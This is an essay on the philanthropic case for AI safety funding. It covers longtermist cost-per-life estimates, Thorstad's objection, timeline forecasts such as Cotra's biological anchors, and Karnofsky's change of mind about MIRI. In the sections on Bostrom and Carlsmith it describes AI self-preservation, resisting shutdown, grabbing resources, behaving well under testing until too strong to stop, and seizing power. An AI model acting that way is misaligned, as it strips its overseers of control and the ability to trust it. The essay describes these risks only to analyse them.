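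Finally, someone alive now must be able to change how the far future goes. Most effects fade, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that for many decisions the near-term effects are the ones that matter. But an effect can last if the world might soon enter one of several states that are hard to leave. Extinction is the obvious example. Rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, since software can copy itself and does not age. The AI might seize power itself, or a dictator might use it to make a regime permanent.

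### One grant, with and without future people

Both kinds of funder can use the same formula:

Expected lives saved = reduction in the probability of extinction × lives at stake

Take an invented grant with these assumptions:

- It costs $100 million.
- It lowers the probability of human extinction by 2.5 in a million.
- Extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive.

Multiplying eight billion by 0.0000025 gives 20,000 expected lives saved, at $5,000 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation at about $5,500, for money directed there from 2022 to 2024. The grant therefore matches one of the best health charities on cost per life saved, even if future people are not counted. However, malaria programmes largely save young children, who have more years left to live than the average person.

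The two ways of saving lives feel very different. GiveWell (2026) estimates that the $1 billion or so it has directed to malaria prevention will save more than 235,000 lives, spread over many countries and years. The AI grant, by contrast, has a 99.99975% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives.

Now keep the grant as it is and count future people, using the three estimates from Greaves and MacAskill:

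| Lives at stake | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion alive today | 20,000 | $5,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 250 million | 40 cents |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 2.5 trillion | 4 thousandths of a cent |
| 10²⁴ (main) | 2.5 million trillion | 4 billionths of a cent |

Even on the restricted estimate, the grant is 12,500 times more cost-effective than malaria nets. A grant that lowered the risk by only two in ten billion would still save a life for $5,000. A longtermist can therefore be very doubtful about a project and still prefer it to malaria nets.

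Greaves and MacAskill made this comparison for three real dangers. They assumed that nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and estimated how many lives $100 would save elsewhere:

| Use of $100 | Main | Low | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
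| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI beats bed nets on all three estimates, and it also has the thinnest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on AI risk, so they rely on judgement. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1–10% they take from expert opinion. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least one in a hundred such catastrophes. Multiplying the two shows that the spending would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000.

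If that catastrophe killed everyone, the same $1 billion would save 80,000 of the people now alive, at $12,500 each. That is a worse use of money than nets, but still a respectable one. In this example, longtermism makes the case for it overwhelming by also counting future people.

When Greaves and MacAskill made their case for strong longtermism, Open Philanthropy was the only large foundation focused on AI risk, and it was spending under $30 million a year on it. They call neglectedness crucial to their argument, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects. AI safety receives far less than that, but the next billion dollars will probably achieve less than the first would have.

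### AI safety for people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for preventing disasters does not need longtermism. They apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Toby Ord's estimates imply a 17% chance over a hundred years that AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war kills at least five billion people. On those estimates, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

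Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more, so the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount for delay. About 80% of the discounted benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is more than the package costs. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits several times larger.

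The weakness is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive. If they are right, a government should fund the package, but a charitable donor has better alternatives. The package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. Even counting five billion deaths worldwide, it costs $80,000 per life, or $16,000 on the more hopeful assumption, and malaria nets save lives for less than either amount.

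AI work might be a better buy than the package as a whole. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for it. To save lives at the same cost as bed nets, $5,500 each, that money would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe with five billion deaths by about 0.036 percentage points. That is one part in 275 of the risk for a donor who puts it at 10%, as Ord does, but more than a third of it for a donor who puts it at 0.1%, which is a lot to expect. The catastrophe must also be fairly near, because most people alive today will have died of other causes in eighty years.

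AI safety can compete with other causes for a donor's money without longtermism if the risk is high, near and reducible. A donor who doubts any of these would also have to count the benefits to future people to justify choosing AI safety.

Caring only about people now alive also changes what one should want from AI, as Bostrom noticed in 2003. He wrote that if extinction would cut about forty years from each of six billion lives, preventing it is very important but belongs in the same broad class as fighting poverty and disease. Advanced technology might also extend the lives of people who would otherwise die of old age, which is a reason to want it soon. A funder who cared only about people now alive would therefore have to weigh deaths from delay against deaths from haste, while a longtermist of Bostrom's kind would always choose safety.

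Shulman and Thornley see longtermism as a political liability, because voters would throw out a government that followed it consistently. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never meet anyone outside. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to campaign instead for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would lower existential risk by almost as much as longtermist policy would. Where voters are willing, governments could then add a few measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild.

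### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that longtermism has drawn money away from global health, and that one of its main arguments fails even if one accepts longtermists' ethics and their use of expected value. In *High risk, low reward*, he objects to combining two beliefs that many longtermists hold: that existential risk is very high, and that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

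Let r be the probability of extinction in each century, and let v be the value of a century that humanity survives. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

Suppose a funder removes a fraction f of this century's risk and cannot affect later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for the centuries that follow, and those add up to v ÷ r. The value of the funder's work is therefore

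(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The level of risk, r, cancels out. When r is 20%, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, but humanity can then expect to last only five centuries, counting this one. When r is 0.1%, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, but humanity can expect to last a thousand centuries. Either way, the reduction is worth a tenth of a century. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century, which is enormous by ordinary standards but not astronomical.

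If ten billion people are born per century and the risk stays constant at 20% per century, only 50 billion people are at stake. The $100 million grant then saves 125,000 expected lives at $800 each. It is still more cost-effective than bed nets, but only by a factor of about seven.

A longtermist might answer that later centuries will be better or more populous than ours, and Thorstad modelled this too. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of our present century. If it grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Growth makes an astronomical difference only when the risk is low, because at 20% per century we are unlikely to survive long enough to benefit. Cutting the risk permanently doesn't help much either. On the model without growth, reducing a 20% risk by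 a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century.

### A danger that passes

The best reply is that today's high risk may not last. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that begins when a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself and ends when it learns to control that power. On this view, if humanity survives the next century or two, it could then last for millions of years.

Thorstad worked out what the reply requires. If risk stays at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then falls for good to a lower level s, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

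f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The first part covers the dangerous period and cannot exceed f × v. The second part is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be huge. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same work is worth only 0.4 centuries, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety. The $100 million grant would cost about $5 per life in the first case and about $200 in the second.

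Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short and followed by very low risk. Sagan and Ord expect humanity to grow wiser, but they say little about how this would cut risk by a factor of hundreds, as the argument requires. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas longtermists mostly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural existential risks at one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A colony on Mars would have little protection from a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth.

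Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that matters most for AI funders, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, distinguishes risks that continue for as long as we are exposed to them, like nuclear war, from risks that come with a transition. Humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once, and a friendly superintelligence might then suppress the other dangers.

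Nobody knows whether it would. If many companies and countries keep building new systems, each system might bring its own danger, and the reply concedes that some risk might persist unless one benign AI gained a permanent advantage. But a longtermist does not have to be confident that it would, because a small chance of a very long future can add more to expected value than a large chance of a short one. The reply puts the chance that something will secure our long-term survival at 5 or 10%.

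The same holds for doubts about the level of risk. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If that rate never changed, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at least ten times lower. Someone who considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should expect humanity to last about 5,500 more years, compared with 1,000 for someone certain of the higher rate.

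Thorstad's objection therefore lowers the value of preventing an AI catastrophe, but only someone almost certain that high risk will continue would put that value near $800 per life. Funders also cannot rely on the common argument that AI safety is astronomically valuable simply because the world is so dangerous, since a world that stays dangerous has little future to protect.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs

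Some people accept the estimates but still refuse to bet on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always favours such gambles. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible objections to their argument.

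Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagined a series of gambles that runs from a certain, modest benefit to a minute chance of an immense one. Each gamble is very slightly less likely to succeed than the one before, but offers a far larger benefit. Anyone who refuses the last gamble must, somewhere along the series, turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the benefit because of a trivial drop in its probability. That seems unreasonable too, and it leads to other strange results. The debate over fanaticism, the view that a minute chance of an immense benefit can be better than a certain, modest one, is unsettled, but rejecting fanaticism clearly has implausible consequences of its own.

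The second reply is that the probabilities in AI safety are not so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks cyclists fanatical for wearing helmets. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, spending $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is ten times the cyclist's risk. The hypothetical $100 million grant, at 2.5 in a million, also exceeds that risk. But a private donor's $10,000 has, on the same estimate, one chance in ten billion of averting the catastrophe, and few people act on odds like that in daily life. The objection therefore applies more to small donors than to a foundation that spends hundreds of millions.

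Small probabilities also enter through estimates of the future population, and a larger budget can't raise them. Even the low estimate of 10¹⁸ people can rest entirely on a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system. A funder who ignores such small chances should use the restricted estimate, which puts the grant's cost at 40 cents per life instead of billionths of a cent. That is still far less than the cost per life of bed nets, provided humanity has another million years.

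### Cluelessness

Critics also doubt that we can predict effects on the far future. Any act, even a shopping trip, changes who meets whom and so eventually who is born, with consequences that nobody could foresee. Greaves and MacAskill answer that these effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expected value calculations. But AI safety research has an intended effect, and they think it is too pessimistic to insist that it is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer.

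Greaves and MacAskill give a medieval example that is harder to dismiss. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have backed spreading Christianity by force, and would probably not have thought of bringing forward the scientific revolution. The considerations they missed counted against their choice, and we may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill suggest including "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" in the calculation as a catch-all, then acting on the best current estimate. This keeps the method consistent, but it doesn't show a funder how the missing considerations would change that estimate.

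Estimates of existential risk are also very uncertain. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) extends the optimiser's curse from charities to rankings of existential risks, where inflated estimates are hard to detect because there is little evidence. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, also by titotal, presents a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

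Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy for the worry that their probabilities are arbitrary, so they work out what a sceptic would have to believe to favour bed nets over AI safety. If there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that chance, then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on nets. They consider that combination of assumptions unreasonable. They admit that others disagree, and some of the experts in the survey evidently put the near-term risk far below 0.001%.

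Other critics prefer a well-measured probability to a vague one, just as many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on an urn with an unknown mix. Greaves and MacAskill think this preference is irrational. They add that, even if it were rational, an altruist should care more about uncertainty in how the world turns out than about uncertainty in their own contribution. The future is already very uncertain, and a grant for AI safety does not necessarily make it more so.

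### People who may never exist

All the larger totals assume that it is good for more happy people to live. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction harms the people it kills, but it does not make people who are never born worse off. Someone with this view can still support AI safety for the sake of people now alive, but will reject lowering the figure from $5,000 per life to 40 cents.

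Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe need not leave the future empty. A superintelligence that took over might spread through space and create vast numbers of digital workers, or a dictator with AI might rule a large human population for a very long time. If many people or other sentient beings will exist either way, the value of improving their lives does not depend on the value of creating them. This reply also answers people who see no point in prolonging a future they expect to be bad overall. But the person-affecting objection still stands if the AI kills everyone and no sentient beings replace us.

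Greaves and MacAskill also claim that when the stakes are very high and the personal sacrifice is small, we ought to do what is close to best, even if we are not utilitarians. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects this claim, partly because of the non-identity problem. Our choices affect who will be born, so people who live in a worse future may owe their existence to the choice that made it worse, and it is unclear whom we have wronged. Greaves and MacAskill respond that governments plainly ought to act on climate change, even though climate policy also changes who is born. The dispute matters little to a foundation already committed to doing the most good.

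### A better future as well as a longer one

MacAskill has since given more weight to how good the future will be if we survive. In the 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, he argues that longtermists should work on this as well as on survival itself. The expected value of the future is the probability that we survive multiplied by the value of the future if we do, so a funder can increase it by raising either one.

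Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and that the future would then be 10% as good as it could be. The future's expected value is 9% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while raising the quality of the future from 10% to 20% would double it to 18%. MacAskill suspects that the shortfall in quality really is larger than the shortfall in survival, because even a rich and peaceful society could waste most of its potential through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds.

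The argument depends on improvements that last, which are harder to identify than deaths averted. People agree that extinction would be bad far more readily than they agree on what an excellent civilisation would be like. Thorstad's models apply here too, since a better future is worth less if it is likely to be short. But if AI could soon lock in a society's rulers and values, the years before then offer an unusual chance to influence both. A longtermist funder might then prioritise work on preventing an AI-assisted coup, or on whether AI systems can suffer, over another project to prevent AI from causing human extinction.

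## What rationalism supplied: arguments, forecasts and people

Calculating the value of AI safety work requires a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe and some idea of when. In the 2000s, no academic field was trying to estimate either. Rationalists had an argument for taking the danger seriously and a habit of making numerical estimates on such questions. Many of them later did the research, donated the money or chose the grants.

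### Why a capable AI might have the wrong goals

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on until human intelligence was left far behind. Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine's goals would be fatal to us unless its makers first solved a very hard problem. The best-known version of this argument is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

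Bostrom starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are separate, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible could become highly intelligent and keep that goal, and its intelligence would only make it better at achieving it. He then claims that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Whatever a machine's goal is, it can usually achieve more with extra money and computers, and it can achieve nothing if someone switches it off. A system with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore have a reason to resist its operators and take resources that people need.

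The makers would have to give the machine a goal whose results they could accept, which is difficult because people value many things at once. If the goal leaves out one of those things, a machine that maximises the goal may sacrifice that thing completely. Testing might not reveal the mistake, since a machine that understood its position could behave well until it was too strong to stop.

None of this shows how likely the outcome is. In 2012 Karnofsky questioned whether a capable AI must have goals at all, and whether one system could become so powerful before anyone noticed that something was wrong.

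### Probabilities and scores

A rationalist who hears that AGI "might" arrive by 2040 will ask for a number, because "might" could mean 2% or 60%. Forecasters can combine a number with other estimates, revise it by Bayes's rule when evidence comes in, and score it afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

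Forecasters also try to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the things they call 80% likely should happen. Respondents to the 2024 LessWrong community survey guessed how many railway stations greater Tokyo has, then estimated the chance that their guess was within 10% of the truth. The 240 people who gave an estimate averaged about 20%, so if they were well calibrated, about 47 of them should have been right, but none were. The organiser admitted that it was a poor question, and a single question can mislead everyone in the same way. Still, few communities test themselves like this and publish the result.

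Rationalists also grade forecasts about AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, a LessWrong post, compares the first year of a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress with what happened. Forecasts can be checked this way only if the events they predict would happen soon and leave survivors, so nobody can build a track record on human extinction. People who trust a good forecaster of chip prices to estimate that risk have to do so without such a record.

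### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky first met these ideas in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He found them fascinating and thought they deserved more attention, but he did not want to fund them. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, but that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was not a strong opportunity for donors. A year later he raised his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, who already supported the institute, in an exchange GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped for inventions such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. Some of the institute's work seemed to Karnofsky a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

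Karnofsky (2012) laid out his full case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. As he understood their view, an AGI might appear within 20 to 100 years and would act to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. People would be unable to stop it, so somebody had to work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" function, one in reasonable harmony with what humans want.

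Karnofsky's first objection was that the plan would probably end in disaster even if the institute proved its design safe and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof. He put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the machine's values might be subtly wrong, or its picture of the world might be faulty in ways that showed only after it had begun to change things. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and that this one risked the world on an untested theory.

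His second objection was that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" does the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected that AGI could too, and a tool-AGI could help people study safety before anyone built an agent. Some supporters replied that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky answered that anyone that reckless would ignore theories of Friendliness, and that security was the way to deal with them.

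He also doubted that AI would leap from narrow skills to general ones. Specialised systems were improving all the time, and he thought they would probably transform both the world and people's ability to prepare for AGI before it arrived. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless.

Karnofsky also harshly criticised the organisation for claiming special insight into rationality when it had few achievements to show for it and few endorsements from people with relevant expertise. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He rejected supporters' argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation, and pointed out that the institute's leading figures rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to set money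 aside in a fund for better organisations later.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had never clearly answered. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most-upvoted article ever on LessWrong. Evidently, readers who had given the institute money and years of attention were willing to upvote good criticism of it.

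### What changed his mind

Four years later, Karnofsky explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he had misread the silence of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic so important must have a community of experts somewhere, and that computer scientists who did not endorse the institute's arguments probably had strong counterarguments they had not bothered to give.

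In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in machine learning. He gathered from them that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal in mind. He skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because its message was so close to what the institute had been saying for years. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that aligning an AI's values with ours was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none of the researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. After the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 he considered the matter settled, because the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not seem to exist.

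Bayes's rule shows why this mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Karnofsky at first thought the institute's worry was 50% likely to be sound. Suppose he also expected experts to stay silent 90% of the time if it was unsound and 30% if it was sound. Their silence would then cut his estimate to 25%. But if experts are silent because they have never considered the question, silence is equally likely either way, and the estimate returns to 50%. What he had learned therefore removed a reason for disbelief but was not in itself evidence that AI is dangerous.

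Karnofsky had some evidence of that kind too. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and he came to think that this might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning also produces systems whose workings are very hard to inspect, whereas his tool-AGI was supposed to show its reasoning. Later events have largely proved him right to change his mind. By early 2026 Coefficient Giving could point to Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, which had helped to build another of Anthropic's products. Companies make agents because customers want the work done for them. He did not need to retract his first objection, because if nobody can make a machine safe by theory alone, there is more reason to worry.

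Karnofsky's opinion of the people had improved as well. MIRI was better run. Its staff, and those at Bostrom's institute, argued that the key scenarios had a probability of at least 1% or 10%, rather than resting their case on infinitesimal chances. Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky had known since 2007, particularly impressed him. Karnofsky also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute. He thought his social circle had influenced him, but only slightly. People are poor judges of such influence, and a sceptic may reasonably think it was greater than he did.

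By early 2015 Karnofsky accepted that the risk was real, but he worried that he was too late, because Elon Musk had given $10 million and the events that convinced Karnofsky might have convinced other donors too. Open Philanthropy spent the year investigating, co-funded a round of research grants with the Future of Life Institute and commissioned a survey of the field. During that year Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI much sooner. In 2016 he put the chance of it arriving within twenty years at 10% or more and called AI risk an outstanding philanthropic opportunity.

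Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, said he was telling this story publicly because philanthropy depends on many judgement calls. In future, he would count a lack of expert endorsement less heavily against an idea and give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. This should help a funder find neglected problems early, but it also weakens an outside check, because the funder will mostly be listening to people they already know.

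### "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad"

In 2019 Open Philanthropy began to examine the beliefs behind its AI grants more formally, through a "worldview investigations" team. Joe Carlsmith joined that year and later led the team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of what the team was testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

"Soon" covered timelines, or forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known report on it. "Fast" covered how quickly AI would surpass human abilities once it came near them, which Tom Davidson modelled from the growth of computing. Davidson and David Roodman studied "big", the question of whether AI could make the world economy grow explosively. Carlsmith worked on "bad", the chance that AI would seize power from people.

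The team wanted the reports to let a thoughtful outsider who did not trust Open Philanthropy's staff follow the reasoning and either accept it or show where it went wrong. Their model was GiveWell's published analysis of malaria nets. They did not expect many people to read the reports so closely, but thought the possibility would keep their own thinking honest. The reports attracted detailed criticism, some of it better than the reports themselves.

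### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's draft of 2020 turned the question of when AGI would come into a question about computing power. It went roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs. A companion report by Carlsmith suggested that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match it.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI of that size. This depends on whether the AI can learn from tasks that last seconds or needs tasks that last months or years.
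3. Add other biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computation in one person's upbringing. The most extreme is the evolution anchor, which *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* describes as the computation of all animals from the first neurons to modern humans.
4. Weight the anchors by plausibility to get a range of training requirements.
5. Forecast how fast chips will get cheaper, budgets will grow and better algorithms will reduce the computation needed.
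6. Find the year in which somebody can afford the training.

GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the early 2050s, but in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviewed Cotra's forecast and found most of it impressively right. AI has improved chiefly through more computing, as she assumed, and she came close on both spending and chip prices. But she underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting efficiency to grow about 30% a year when the actual figure was nearer 200%. Effective computing power (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently it is used) grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas her model and Davidson's later version implied 3.6-fold.

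The growth rate affects the forecast much more than the choice of anchor does. In a simplified calculation where AGI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would get there in about 22 years, in 2042, and growth of 10.7 times a year in about 12, in 2032. Making the target a thousand times harder adds only about three years at the faster rate. Critics had made fun of the evolution anchor, but the forecast went wrong on the growth rate.

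Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, because a general system might be harder to improve than performance on a fixed test. Later research found that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is higher on hard ones, where there is more left to improve. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead the safety group Apollo Research, noticed that Cotra had entered some of the crucial rates as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

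Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by early 2026, but he had also argued that AGI could come early through either a new approach or quick success with the existing one. He was right about the direction of Cotra's error. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. That date is still a forecast, and the model may need another large correction.

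### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's report of 2021, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
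| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the flawed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

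Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

In Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, a 0.1% risk meant a cost of $12,500 for each present-day life saved. With Carlsmith's 5% risk and the other assumptions unchanged, the cost falls to $250, far below that of malaria nets. A donor who accepts Carlsmith's estimate therefore needs longtermism much less to justify the spending. However, the share of the risk that the money would remove is still a guess, and Carlsmith's catastrophe would not necessarily kill everyone.

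Events have since supported the first two claims, and treating them as certain while keeping Carlsmith's estimates for the other four gives about 10%. People disagree about those four. Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which an analyst splits an outcome into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and gets a misleadingly small product. The analyst may forget that later steps become more likely if the early ones come true, or may miss other routes to the same result. Putting each of Carlsmith's six claims at 90% gives 53%. Karnofsky's third objection of 2012 relied on the opposite intuition, that a story with many necessary parts is less likely than it sounds. Both warnings are sound, but neither establishes what probability each claim should get.

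### What shorter timelines do to a budget

The date matters to a funder as much as the probability. A grant that helps undergraduates become AI safety researchers may take ten years to produce results. That is soon enough if transformative AI comes in 2053, but the grant is nearly useless if the AI comes in 2030. A shorter timeline is a reason to fund people and projects that can produce results immediately.

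Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, worked on global health and for years doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. In his annual letter of March 2026, he admitted that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had. He had half expected progress to slow down each year, but it had not. New models were also reaching benchmark scores sooner than most specialists had forecast, and sooner still than most "superforecasters" had. Superforecasters have excellent records on ordinary political and economic questions, but that skill had evidently not carried over to AI.

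Berger's staff now pay more attention to the chance that little time is left. Claire Zabel, a senior grantmaker, is building a team to prepare for that case. The organisation still diversifies its grants and prefers work that would be useful in many different futures, which seems wise given the history of biological anchors. Berger noted that investors inflate bubbles by extrapolating from recent growth.

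Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson all left during 2025, Carlsmith for Anthropic. Berger was sorry to lose them but said he increasingly needed people who could turn such research into a plan for grants. A funder can read a good paper on how AI might do safety research and still be far from knowing whom to fund.

### Readers who became researchers and funders

Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* mentions that Yudkowsky never attended college. He recruited largely through his writing, and Tallinn was one of his readers. Muehlhauser was a blogger who became active on LessWrong, ran MIRI and then joined Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead its AI policy grants. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky asks what "Paul" is doing for MIRI and learns that he is working on a problem in mathematical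 logic. This was Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the training of AI on human preferences and advised Cotra on her forecast. Several rationalist writers now choose grants as evaluators in the S-process or for Lightcone Commons.

These are a few prominent careers, and surveys give a broader picture. The newest results listed in LessWrong's *Surveys* are those for 2024, published in March 2025. Of 279 people who took part, 265 answered whether they considered themselves members of the effective altruism community:

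| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 26.0% |
| Sorta | 30.6% |
| No | 43.4% |

Asked about the AI alignment community, 23.8% of respondents answered yes and 28.8% "sorta". About one in eight had found a job or an employee through LessWrong. Only 5% had discovered the site through effective altruism, while 22% had found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online. The sample was small, with half as many respondents as the previous year's survey, and self-selected, so it probably overstates how involved the average reader is.

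Rationalism also brought people into effective altruism. In a survey of effective altruists from the mid-2010s, LessWrong was one of the three most common places where people had first heard of the movement. The two communities share many members, but by 2024 effective altruism had plenty of recruiting channels of its own, and its members supported a wide range of causes. In that year's EA Survey, 55% of respondents had first heard of the movement through outreach, such as an advertisement or a book by an effective altruist. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that at least half of respondents wanted significant resources for every cause on the list. Even mental health, which came last, was a top or near-top priority for 19%.

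### Where the two communities part

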